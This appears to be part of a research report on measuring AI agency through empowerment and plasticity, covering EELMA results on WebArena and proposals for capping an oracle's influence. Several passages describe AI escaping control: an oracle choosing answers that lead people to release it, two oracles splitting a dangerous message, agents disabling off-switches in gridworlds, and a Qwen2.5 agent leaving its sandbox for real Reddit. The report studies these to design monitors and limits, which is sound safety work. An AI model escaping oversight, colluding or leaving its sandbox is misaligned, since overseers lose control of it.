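Before its first move, the agent has three actions, but going left and going right both lead to the same fifty-fifty gamble. It can't predict any difference between those two, so it has two distinguishable options and its empowerment is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. In the trap, every action has the same result, so its empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$. Once the agent has seen the sign, its three actions have three different predictable results, and its empowerment is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits, the maximum for three actions. Wilson and colleagues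 label these scores intermediate, low and high agency.

Reading the sign doesn't change the maze, so the increase in subjective empowerment from 1 bit to 1.585 bits comes entirely from what the agent learns. An agent that already knew where the cheese was would have 1.585 bits from the start.

The first score also depends on looking only one step ahead. Over two steps, a closed-loop agent has 1.585 bits at the start, because it can plan to read the sign and then go to the cheese or the shock, or stay at the cue. An open-loop agent, which must commit to both moves in advance, has 1 bit.

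Wilson and colleagues infer from these scores how a system can be governed. A system with 0 bits responds only to external controls, such as physical barriers. One with an intermediate score responds to direct external controls and to attempts to shape its preferences. A system with the maximum score requires "internalist" governance: social, normative or preference-changing input that engages the system's own model of the world. As empowerment rises, regulators would therefore have to rely less on barriers and more on influencing what systems want.

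The maze provides little support for this. All three scores belong to one agent at different points in its journey, and its preferences stay the same throughout. In the trap, it still prefers cheese to shocks and would start planning again if someone lifted it out, so a score of 0 describes its situation, not what kind of system it is. Barriers also work on agents with high empowerment. If someone blocked one arm of the maze after the agent had read the sign, its score would fall from 1.585 bits to 1.

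### Two difficulties with the maze

Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that loves cheese would always have zero effective empowerment (which they call "actual" empowerment). It always reads the sign and then goes to the cheese, so its actions never vary in a way that affects the result. They compare it to a footballer in front of an open goal, who could kick the ball anywhere but has only one option because they want to score.

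Effective empowerment is an awkward measure of agency because, after reading the sign, an agent that chooses among its three actions at random scores 1.585 bits, while one that reliably gets what it wants scores zero. Wilson and colleagues therefore use potential empowerment, but this doesn't depend on the agent's preferences. An agent that loves cheese, one that loves shocks and one that acts at random all score 1.585 bits once they have read the sign. Neither version identifies which agent is pursuing a goal, as measures of goal-directedness are meant to do.

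The other difficulty is what counts as an observation. In the standard version of the maze, included in the software package pymdp, the agent observes its position (four possibilities), its reward (cheese, shock or nothing) and the direction of the sign (left or right), which makes $4 \times 3 \times 2 = 24$ possible observations. Because the agent can see which arm it is in, going left and going right lead to different observations even before it knows where the cheese is. Empowerment is therefore at its maximum from the start, and reading the sign cannot raise it. Wilson and colleagues designed their simpler maze to avoid this.

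They suggest counting only the kinds of observation that the agent has preferences about, which in this maze means the reward. This restores all three original scores. Before the first move, for example, both arms lead to cheese or shock with equal chances and the cue leads to neither, so there are again two distinguishable options. However, auditors would then need to know what the system wants, and not needing to know this was an advantage of the original measure. An active inference agent has its preferences written down, but a language model doesn't, and if auditors have to guess which observations matter to it, their guess will partly determine the score.

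### EELMA

Nobody can list everything that a language-model agent might do. In such an agent, a language model repeatedly reads the state of a website or some other environment and decides what to click or type. Song and colleagues estimate its effective empowerment from records of its behaviour, using a method they call EELMA. For each step in the record, EELMA takes the current state $s$, the action $a$ and a state $s_*$ from a randomly chosen later step. It then estimates how much the action changed the chances of reaching that later state:

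$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(s_* \mid s, a)}{P(s_* \mid s)}\right]$$

If a click makes a page four times as likely to appear later, and that page does appear, that case contributes 2 bits. The score is the average over all cases.

Text makes this harder because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state, but a program that counts strings would treat them as two. EELMA first turns each text into a short list of numbers, and training makes these lists similar for texts with similar meanings. It then uses two multiple-choice InfoNCE tests in which a network has to pick out the true later observation. The network receives only the current observation in one test, and also receives the action in the other. The estimate is the difference between the two results, so it leaves out whatever could be predicted from the current state alone.

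Each test gives a lower bound on a mutual information, but the difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low. Song and colleagues checked their estimates in two text-based games where they could also count outcomes directly. In Gridworld, a language model moves around a five-by-five grid with boxes in it. In the Tower of Hanoi, it moves four disks between three rods and may not put a larger disk on a smaller one. The average estimate was too high in Gridworld (0.149 bits, against 0.134 from direct counting) and too low in the Tower of Hanoi (0.223 against 0.295).

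EELMA did better at ranking states. Its rank correlation with direct counting was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means the same order. The scores also made intuitive sense. In Gridworld, an agent walled in by fixed boxes had very little empowerment, an agent with a way out had more, and an agent that could push the boxes had the most.

The test was harder when another language model paraphrased the descriptions. Direct counting then had a typical error of 0.302 bits in Gridworld and 0.438 in the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.048 and 0.127 for EELMA. But an appendix to the paper reports an average EELMA estimate of only 0.025 bits for the paraphrased Tower of Hanoi. That is less than a tenth of the true value, which is hard to reconcile with a typical error of 0.127 bits. An underestimate that large would make an agent with considerable control look almost powerless.

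Song and colleagues then varied the agents. Removing chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, lowered effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting the agent remember its last three steps raised the Tower of Hanoi score from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Larger Qwen2.5 models scored higher than smaller ones, but Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 showed no such pattern.

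Song and colleagues also applied EELMA to WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on sandboxed websites modelled on real ones. For four models, they compared empowerment with discounted reward, which is higher when an agent succeeds in fewer steps. The rank correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94 on a code-hosting site, a discussion forum and a shop's administration panel, but there was no clear relationship on the shop itself. They suggest that the shopping tasks depend more on reasoning about prices than on getting to the right page. When they pooled all sixteen combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, although simpler measures, such as how many different pages an agent visited, did worse.

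The experiment that bears most directly on safety involved a login. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from the shop's administration panel, so the agent had to find a username and password elsewhere and type them in. GPT-4o with a one-step memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.365 bits on average, against −0.127 bits for invalid ones. (Averaging within each attempt first gives 0.268 and −0.094.) True mutual information is never negative, so the negative scores are estimation errors, but the gap was statistically significant. EELMA was given no information that passwords matter and no reward for logging in. Valid logins scored higher because the agent could reach much more of the site afterwards.

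Newer models have superseded all those in these experiments, which included GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the OpenAI models completed more than 18 per cent of the tasks on any WebArena site, so the correlations describe agents that usually failed and may not hold for agents that usually succeed. Applying the method to newer agents should be cheap, since training the estimator on WebArena added only about 5 per cent to the cost of collecting the records. Song and colleagues suggest using the method to monitor deployed agents. They also mention using it as a training objective, but warn that optimising for empowerment could encourage unsafe exploration and gaming of the metric.

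### Agency or competence

Song and colleagues hypothesise that empowerment is a proxy for an agent's overall capability, but they don't claim to have measured agency in general. Most of their evidence concerns competence. Removing chain of thought reduced the agent's ability to work out how to reach its goal. It still had instructions to reach that goal, and its affordances hadn't changed, because it had the same moves in the same grid. In terms of Bengio and colleagues' three pillars, the empowerment score fell because intelligence fell.

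The theory behind the hypothesis is also about competence. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem by Vivek Myers and colleagues, in which an agent's empowerment roughly sets a minimum for its average reward across many possible goals. The theorem assumes, among other things, that rewards are equally likely to be anywhere and that the agent tends to choose better actions over worse ones. Under those assumptions, high empowerment implies high capability. But a certificate would need low empowerment to imply low capability, which doesn't follow.

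Even as a measure of competence, the score is hard to interpret. The following figures compare two of the models in WebArena.

| Site | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, o3 | Empowerment, GPT-4o | Empowerment, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code hosting | 14.4% | 12.2% | 0.51 bits | 0.38 bits |
| Forum | 14.2% | 17.1% | 0.71 bits | 0.39 bits |
| Shop administration | 14.8% | 17.0% | 0.46 bits | 0.36 bits |
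| Shop | 12.8% | 15.0% | 0.69 bits | 0.55 bits |

o3 completed more tasks than GPT-4o on three of the four sites, but its empowerment was lower on all four. The strong correlations depend on discounted reward, which penalised o3 because it usually took more steps.

Incompetence can also raise the empowerment score. Song and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service job. On airline tasks, the larger models had more empowerment and did better. On retail tasks, where every model failed at least 93 per cent of the time, the smaller models had more empowerment. They made up many different invalid commands and got many different error messages back. Because the commands determined the messages, this counted as influence.

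Qwen2.5 also had a surprisingly high empowerment score on the WebArena forum, although it did badly at the tasks there. In 43 of 106 runs it left the sandbox, mostly for the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat the score as inflated, because leaving didn't help with the tasks. Someone looking for unwanted agency might see it differently, since a monitor should flag a model that leaves its sandbox, even if the model was only confused. Whether the high score counts as an error therefore depends on whether one wants to measure competence or reach.

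The login experiment has a similar ambiguity. EELMA gave high scores to successful logins and low scores to failed ones, as a measure of control should. But an agent that tries fifty wrong passwords shows as much interest in getting in as one that guesses correctly the first time. A monitor that used only empowerment would detect the break-in but miss the failed attempts.

The scores also depend on the tasks people assign. EELMA doesn't take the agent's instructions into account, so if different instructions lead an agent to act differently on the same page, the difference counts as variation in its actions. A competent agent with many different tasks can therefore score well. If it instead used every task to pursue one aim of its own, it would tend to behave the same way each time, and its score would fall towards zero, as it does for the agent that loves cheese. EELMA seems to measure how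 effectively an agent turns varied instructions into varied results. This is useful to know about an assistant, but measuring it would be a poor way to find out whether a supposedly non-agentic system has acquired a goal.

### Plasticity

A system can influence its surroundings without responding to them, like a car alarm that goes off at random. Abel and colleagues argue that agency also involves plasticity, which they define as how much a system's observations affect its actions. In a post also called *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel (2025) describes a system that cannot adapt as just "pushing" and one that cannot steer as just absorbing.

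The definition uses directed information, which also serves to define closed-loop empowerment. Empowerment is the directed information from actions to observations, and plasticity is the directed information from observations to actions. Abel and colleagues generalise the formula so that the two can come from different periods. When all the observations come before the actions, plasticity is

$$I(O_{a:b} \to A_{c:d}) = \sum_{t=c}^{d} I(O_{a:b}; A_t \mid O^{a-1}, A^{t-1})$$

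Here $O_{a:b}$ means the observations from step $a$ to step $b$, and $A_{c:d}$ means the actions from step $c$ to step $d$. $O^{a-1}$ means all observations before step $a$, and $A^{t-1}$ means all actions before step $t$. Each term is the information that the chosen observations give about one action, beyond what earlier observations and actions give. For example, one could use the formula to measure how much a chatbot's replies this afternoon depend on what people wrote to it this morning.

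A system that always gives the same answer has zero plasticity, and so does one that answers completely at random. The definition is symmetrical, so a system's plasticity equals its surroundings' empowerment over it. If Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's influence on Bob's play is both her empowerment and his plasticity.

Abel and colleagues prove that plasticity and empowerment can conflict. They illustrate this with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the first room the lever does nothing and a coin toss determines the light, so the mouse can respond to the light but can't control it. The lever works more often in each successive room, and in the last room it controls the light completely. The mouse's empowerment is highest there, but it can't learn anything from the light except what it decided itself.

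In general, if a system has $|A|$ possible actions and $|O|$ possible observations, then over the same $T$ steps

$$\text{empowerment} + \text{plasticity} \le T \cdot \min(\log_2 |A|, \log_2 |O|)$$

Both quantities here are for the system's actual policy. (Abel and colleagues print the bound with one step fewer, which would make it zero for a single exchange.) The bound holds because the two directed quantities add up to the ordinary mutual information between the full sequences of actions and observations. This sum cannot exceed the uncertainty in either sequence, and $T$ choices among $|A|$ actions contain at most $T \log_2 |A|$ bits. A system well below this limit can increase both quantities at once, so they conflict only near the limit.

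### A predictor that reads much and controls little

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. A predictor that responded to everything it read but controlled nothing would then not be an agent. Designers of a system like Scientist AI would hope for roughly this profile. Measuring plasticity as well as empowerment also distinguishes a useful predictor, which has to respond to evidence, from a stopped clock, which has no empowerment either.

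However, reading a lot doesn't necessarily mean high plasticity. A verifier that reads a thousand-page proof and replies only "valid" or "invalid" has a plasticity of at most 1 bit per verdict, because plasticity is limited by the smaller of the information it takes in and the information it puts out.

The limit can't certify that a system has little influence on the world, because it bounds only the system's effective empowerment over its own later observations. Suppose that half the proofs a verifier receives are valid, in no predictable order, and that it always judges them correctly. Its plasticity is then 1 bit per verdict, which is the maximum, so this empowerment must be zero. That gives the kind of upper bound a certificate needs, without anyone having to list all the ways in which the verdicts could affect the world. But if the verifier judged drug trials, its verdicts could decide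 which drugs went on sale, and the calculation would be exactly the same as long as they didn't affect which trials it saw next.

The zero can also result from determinism. Abel and colleagues point out that deterministic surroundings force a system's plasticity to zero, because the surroundings could not have responded differently. By symmetry, a system that always responds the same way to the same history has zero effective empowerment, even if its responses determine everything that happens next. Many chatbots choose their words with some randomness, which their operators can switch off. Switching it off would reduce the chatbots' effective empowerment to zero, but people would still read their answers and act on them.

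For example, Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, trained a policy to maximise plasticity in a world with two states and two actions. In one state, the action determines which state comes next, and in the other it has no effect. The policy ended up with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment. Its empowerment was zero because it took one fixed action in each state, even though its action in the controllable state still determined what happened next. Its scores could therefore be mistaken for those of a system that reads much and controls little. The policy with the most empowerment chose at random between the two actions, with probabilities of one third and two thirds in the controllable state.

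Lucas and Precup also tried a grid with two rooms joined by a bridge. In one room the agent could move freely, and in the other every action sent it to a random square. An agent trained to maximise plasticity crossed the bridge to the random room, where it had the most to react to and no control over where it went. It had to steer to get there, so rewarding a system for being easily influenced can produce goal-directed behaviour, at least when the system can choose its surroundings.

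Whether a language model fits the profile is disputed. Hadi's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* describes a March 2026 seminar at which the psychologist Alison Gopnik suggested that a base model, which has learned only to predict text, might have high plasticity and low empowerment. Its outputs are very sensitive to the text it receives, but they don't change the model. Abel tentatively agreed about plasticity, at least within a single conversation, but said that over weeks or months it would be zero unless someone updated the model's weights. He was less sure that the model's empowerment was low, because its outputs can substantially influence the people who use it.

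## The case for capping or penalising an oracle's influence

One way to limit a system's influence is to penalise influence during training. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrated the idea with a cleaning robot. Its owners might want it never to carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it doesn't plan to use the water there. Amodei and colleagues suggested subtracting empowerment from the robot's reward, so that it would avoid positions where it could easily do damage. Similarly, an oracle that could talk its readers into anything is worrying even if all its answers so far have been honest.

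### Building the measure

Suppose an engineer asks a verifier whether a bridge design is safe. The verifier's action $A$ is its verdict, and the question $q$ is the design. The outcome $Y$ could be the engineer's decision the next day, the council's vote a month later or the state of the bridge in ten years. The verifier's potential empowerment for this question is

$$E(q) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; Y \mid q)$$

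where $p(a)$ is a distribution from which an auditor draws verdicts at random, ignoring what the verifier would have said.

The score depends on the choice of outcome and horizon. Suppose the engineer follows the verifier's verdict nine times out of ten and otherwise does the opposite, the council treats the engineer's advice the same way, and the builders treat the council's vote the same way. The verifier then has 0.531 bits of influence over the engineer, 0.320 over the council and 0.198 over whether the bridge is built. The score falls because each step adds noise, even though the bridge matters more than the engineer's opinion of it.

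This is an example of the data-processing inequality from information theory. If an answer affects later events only through an intermediate step, those events cannot carry more information about the answer than that step does. An auditor who wants an upper bound should therefore measure as early as possible, when people decide what to do with the answer.

The auditor should also hold the question fixed. Otherwise, accurate verdicts would share information with later collapses even if nobody read them, just as unread weather forecasts share information with rain. A certificate should use the highest $E(q)$ over all questions, because an oracle with little influence over most people might have a lot over one person.

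Running this experiment on real engineers would mean giving them random verdicts about real bridges. Auditors would have to use simulated readers or harmless questions instead, and the responses might differ from those of engineers dealing with real bridges. However, auditors can find an upper bound on the oracle's influence without running the experiment.

### Bounds from the interface

The data-processing inequality implies that no outcome can carry more information about an answer than the answer itself contains. The number of possible answers therefore limits this information for every outcome and over every time horizon.

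| What the system may output | Possible outputs | Upper bound on influence |
|---|---|---|
| One accept-or-reject verdict | 2 | 1 bit |
| 1,000 accept-or-reject verdicts | $2^{1000}$ | 1,000 bits |
| A probability stored in 16 bits | 65,536 | 16 bits |
| 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | $10^{2500}$ | about 8,300 bits |

(A token is a word or a piece of a word, and each one contributes at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits.)

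These bounds hold only if the listed outputs are the system's only way of affecting anything. A verifier that can also decline to answer has three possible outputs, and its limit rises to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. If it can instead delay each of its two verdicts by any of sixteen distinguishable amounts, it has 32 outputs and a limit of 5 bits. Interface engineers have to close such gaps, for example by releasing every verdict after the same fixed time.

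A verifier's influence also depends on how many verdicts it gives. Suppose another AI submits 1,024 plans to a verifier and carries out the only one that the verifier accepts. Each verdict is just a yes or no, but together they determine which of the 1,024 plans is carried out, which gives the verifier 10 bits of influence over what happens next.

Like the stakes, the number of readers doesn't affect the limit. If a million people read the same yes-or-no answer, the limit is still 1 bit, however much they do in response.

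### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke design an oracle around this kind of bound. They start from a deliberately pessimistic model, in which a superintelligent oracle gets the highest possible reward for escaping from its box and at least one of its possible outputs would lead people to release it. Such an oracle would choose that output. Their low-bandwidth oracle can't, because it must choose from a list of allowed answers that excludes any that might lead to its release. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

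The resulting cap of $\log_2 |L|$ bits per answer makes the possible answers easier to check, though it doesn't make any particular answer harmless. With a limit of 5 bits there are 32 possible answers, and a committee could think through what would happen after each one. It could not do this one by one for the 65,536 values of a 16-bit probability, or for every possible page of text.

A short list can still be useful. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, the list contains the companies on a stock exchange, and the question is which share will do best over the next week. After the week is over, the oracle's reward is

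$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1}$$

where $r(o)$ is the rank of the company it named. With 32 companies, naming the best performer earns 1, naming the fourth best earns about 0.90, and naming the worst earns 0. They also suggest asking which of several research projects to fund. The funders would back the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice turned out.

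The rewards have to be episodic, meaning that the oracle's reward depends on one answer and on nothing that happens after that episode ends. Otherwise, the oracle might give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together. The same problem arises with several oracles. Suppose the designers believe that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. But if they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, and both would benefit from the escape.

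So two safe 5-bit answers don't necessarily make a safe 10-bit answer, and a verifier's thousand verdicts may not be safe merely because each one is. The 5-bit threshold is also only an illustration, since Armstrong and O'Rourke don't explain how to find the real one. It may not stay fixed either: according to *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a check before launch that no single answer can do much harm tests a quantity that later interaction changes. (Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, doesn't limit the length of answers and instead changes what earns the oracle its reward.)

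### Empowerment as a penalty

A short list is no use to a developer whose oracle has to write paragraphs. The obvious alternative is to let the oracle write what it likes and charge it for influence during training:

$$\text{training loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \lambda \times \text{empowerment}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each bit of empowerment. Training would then favour an oracle that predicts well and has little influence. Whether this works depends on which version of empowerment the formula uses, and for a single answer neither version does what the developer wants.

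We can compare four ways the verifier might respond to the same design when the engineer follows the verdict nine times out of ten.

| How the verifier responds | Potential empowerment | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the honest verdict | 0.531 bits | 0 bits |
| Always gives the opposite verdict, to manipulate the engineer | 0.531 bits | 0 bits |
| Gives the honest verdict nine times out of ten | 0.531 bits | 0.211 bits |
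| Tosses a coin | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |

Potential empowerment doesn't depend on the policy, so the penalty adds the same constant to the loss of all four verifiers, and raising $\lambda$ doesn't change their ranking.

Effective empowerment depends on the policy, but it cannot exceed the uncertainty about which verdict the verifier will give. A deterministic verifier always gives the same verdict on the same design, so its penalty is zero, as it would be for Wilson and colleagues' cheese-loving agent. The penalty is zero whether the verdict is honest or manipulative, and however much the engineer relies on it. Because the penalty discourages randomness, it ranks a verifier that is honest nine times out of ten below one that always lies.

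The reason Bengio and colleagues give for Scientist AI's narrow affordances has the same limitation. They write that it has no degrees of freedom in choosing its output, because its training objective has a single best solution, which assigns one correct probability to each query. In this report's terms, its effective empowerment is therefore zero, but its potential empowerment could be as high as 16 bits if it reports a 16-bit probability. A manipulative predictor might also give only one output per query. Scientist AI would be safer because its one output is correct, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a real network will only approximate the best solution.

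A developer could try to make the penalty work by measuring influence across different questions instead of holding the question fixed. Suppose that half the proofs a verifier receives are valid and that its users always act on its verdicts. If it judges every proof correctly, its verdicts are evenly split and each has 1 bit of influence. It could reduce this influence to 0.469 bits by calling 90 per cent of the proofs valid, but then it would be right about at most 60 per cent of all the proofs. The penalty now has an effect, but it works by making the verdicts less informative.

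One of the two ways out of this dilemma is to penalise the situations that an answer leads to. Suppose an oracle can give a forecast, or give the same forecast and also suggest that the user connect it to their email. Both answers have the same prediction loss. After the first, the oracle can send one more yes-or-no answer (1 bit), and after the second, it can send a message of a hundred letters and spaces (475 bits). With $\lambda = 0.01$, the second answer's penalty is 4.74 higher, so training would favour the first.

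Penalising influence works only if training judges each answer by what happens afterwards. The designers of Scientist AI want to avoid that, because a system that learns to choose answers for their effects has started to acquire goals. The penalty would teach the oracle to steer events, even if only towards situations in which it has less influence.

The other option is to penalise the interface instead of the oracle. A developer can compare several designs and choose the one with the lowest sum of prediction loss and $\lambda$ times capacity. For example, Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail that withholds an answer if the estimated probability of harm is above a threshold. If the software passes on only whether the probability is above the threshold, the limit drops from 16 bits to 1 and the same answers get through. The penalty here guides the developers' choice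 of design, and they could apply it once, before training starts.

### Penalties that researchers have tested

The tested methods most similar to an empowerment penalty come from research on side effects, mostly between 2018 and 2020. Researchers designed them for agents that move around and push things, and none of them measures influence in bits.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty whenever the agent's present state $s_t$ compares badly with a baseline state $s'_t$:

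$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

Here $R(x; s)$ is how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $s$, from 0 (impossible) to 1. If a world has ten states and the agent's last move made four of them permanently unreachable, the penalty is up to 0.4. In one of their gridworlds, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, from which nobody can retrieve it. An agent with this penalty took a slightly longer path and left the box where it could still be moved.

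The choice of baseline mattered as much as the formula. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had never done anything, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt collected the reward and then put the vase back, so that it broke as it would have done anyway. The stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, avoided both problems.

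Krakovna and colleagues decided against using empowerment because it could miss some kinds of damage. An agent that destroyed a vase and put something else in its place might be able to reach as many states as before, so its empowerment would be unchanged and the agent would not be penalised for the damage.

Relative reachability penalises only lost options, so an agent can gain as much power as it likes for free. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) charges for changes in both directions. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals $R_1, R_2, \ldots$, which can be random, and compare how well it could pursue each of them after an action $a$ and after doing nothing ($\varnothing$):

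$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

$R$ is the reward for the actual task, and $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total future reward the agent could earn for goal $i$ if it took action $a$ and then acted optimally for that goal. For example, suppose the agent could earn 10, 8 and 6 on three auxiliary goals after doing nothing, and 10, 2 and 7 after pushing a crate. The absolute changes are 0, 6 and 1, which sum to 7, and the denominator is 10 + 8 + 6 = 24. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the penalty for pushing the crate is about 0.20, and the improvement on the third goal adds to it.

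Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds and changed one design choice at a time.

| Penalty | Keeps crate out of corner | Avoids bumping into human | Leaves off-switch alone | Doesn't put rescued vase back | Doesn't stop the human's pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, decreases only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
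| AUP, baseline of never acting | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The off-switch column is the most relevant here. Disabling the switch keeps the agent's options open, so a penalty on decreases alone doesn't discourage it. The relative reachability in this table uses the baseline of never acting, and Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tests if it used their design choices. Their own method worked with as few as five random auxiliary goals. A version of it that learned by trial and error, without a perfect model of the world, failed the off-switch test because it compared actions only one step ahead. With $\lambda$ above 1, the agent never finished a task that ended when it reached its goal.

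AUP avoids the dilemma above because its penalty depends on the particular action, even if the policy is deterministic. In principle, a developer could apply it to an oracle by comparing each answer with silence. But a correct warning that a bridge is unsafe would change the future a great deal, and AUP would penalise it in the same way as a harmful lie. Using AUP would also require training to account for each answer's consequences, as with the penalty on later situations.

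Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife, a much larger setting than those used before. SafeLife is a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain cells, and the side-effect score measures how much it disturbs green cells that its reward ignores. Wainwright and Eckersley, who designed the game, had written in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that AUP needed more research before anyone could use it in large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network produced from random exploration. They compared AUP with a standard learning algorithm, PPO, that had no penalty.

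| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

In two of the three tasks where nothing moved by itself, an agent with a naive penalty on any difference from the starting state caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent, but it also earned less reward. In the task with randomly appearing cells, the naive agent usually earned nothing. The AUP agent became more cautious when the final value of $\lambda$ was 0.5, and it stopped moving at higher values. An oracle under a heavy penalty might similarly stop saying anything useful. All these scores come from the levels the agents trained on.

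Turner's POWER, by contrast, is a measure with theorems about it and not a penalty that anyone tested in these experiments. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define it as

$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent could earn from state $s$ if its goal were $R$. The discount rate $\gamma$ sets how much weight later rewards get, and the average is over a chosen distribution of goals. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2, one that can move to either of two states and stay there has 2/3, and one with four such states to choose from has 4/5. The main theorem is that in environments with certain symmetries, including many in which someone can shut the agent down, most goals make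 it optimal to keep options open.

Unlike empowerment, POWER can take account of stakes, but only if the distribution of goals does. If every state's reward is equally variable, a switch for a lamp and a switch for the electricity of a million houses both score 2/3. If the lamp's rewards instead vary only between 0.49 and 0.51, having the choice adds about 0.003 to the lamp switch's score, compared with 0.167 for the houses. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand how much each outcome matters. Like potential empowerment, POWER is a property of the state, so penalising it at a fixed state would again have no effect on training.

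### From limiting the AI's power to preserving people's

More recent work has shifted from penalising an AI's own power to measuring its effect on human power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an AI whose objective is to increase human power, based on goals people might have rather than a guess at their actual goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops the theory further, with the working hypothesis that an AI could be both safe and useful without information about anyone's actual goals. Both designs are for agents, and the 2025 paper even suggests that the agent could plan with a world model like Scientist AI's, which would make the non-agentic predictor a component of an agent.

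In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measure how an assistant that helps one user affects bystanders. Their example is a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for colleagues to organise their own work. They train an assistant to increase one user's effective empowerment in a gridworld, then compare a bystander's effective empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of randomly generated environments, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective, though a more capable assistant didn't always do more harm.

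According to Yang and colleagues, relative reachability and AUP could miss this kind of loss. A state may remain reachable only because of what someone else does, while the bystander's own actions no longer make any difference. The equivalent for an oracle would be to measure how much its readers' choices still affect what happens to them, which is a better guide to harm than the number of answers it could give. But effective empowerment has the same weakness for people as for oracles, because a bystander who always takes the same route scores zero whether or not the assistant has blocked every other one.

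### What a cap costs in usefulness

Armstrong and Levinstein pointed out in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) that an AI's impact must be kept low but still be high enough for the AI to do useful work. For an oracle that helps with decisions, we can calculate the minimum impact.

Suppose a user has to choose between two options, exactly one of which is right. Each is equally likely to be right, and the user has no information about which one is, so without help they succeed half the time. To find out how much influence an oracle needs to raise this to 90 per cent, let $X$ be the right option, $A$ the oracle's answer and $D$ the user's decision.

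1. Before the decision, the uncertainty about $X$ is 1 bit.
2. If the decision is right 90 per cent of the time, someone who sees only the decision still has some uncertainty about $X$. It is at most $0.9 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.9} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.1} \approx 0.469$ bits.
3. The decision therefore shares at least $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits with the right option.
4. The user has no other source of information, so all of this must have come through the answer. By the data-processing inequality, $I(A; D) \ge I(X; D) \ge 0.531$ bits.

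The oracle's capacity to influence the decision must be at least this high. The same calculation gives the minimum for other success rates.

| User's success rate | Minimum influence over the decision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 60% | 0.029 bits |
| 75% | 0.189 bits |
| 90% | 0.531 bits |
| 99% | 0.919 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |

A user who already knows something needs less help. If their own clue is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever way it points, they need at least about 0.253 bits from the oracle to be right 90 per cent of the time.

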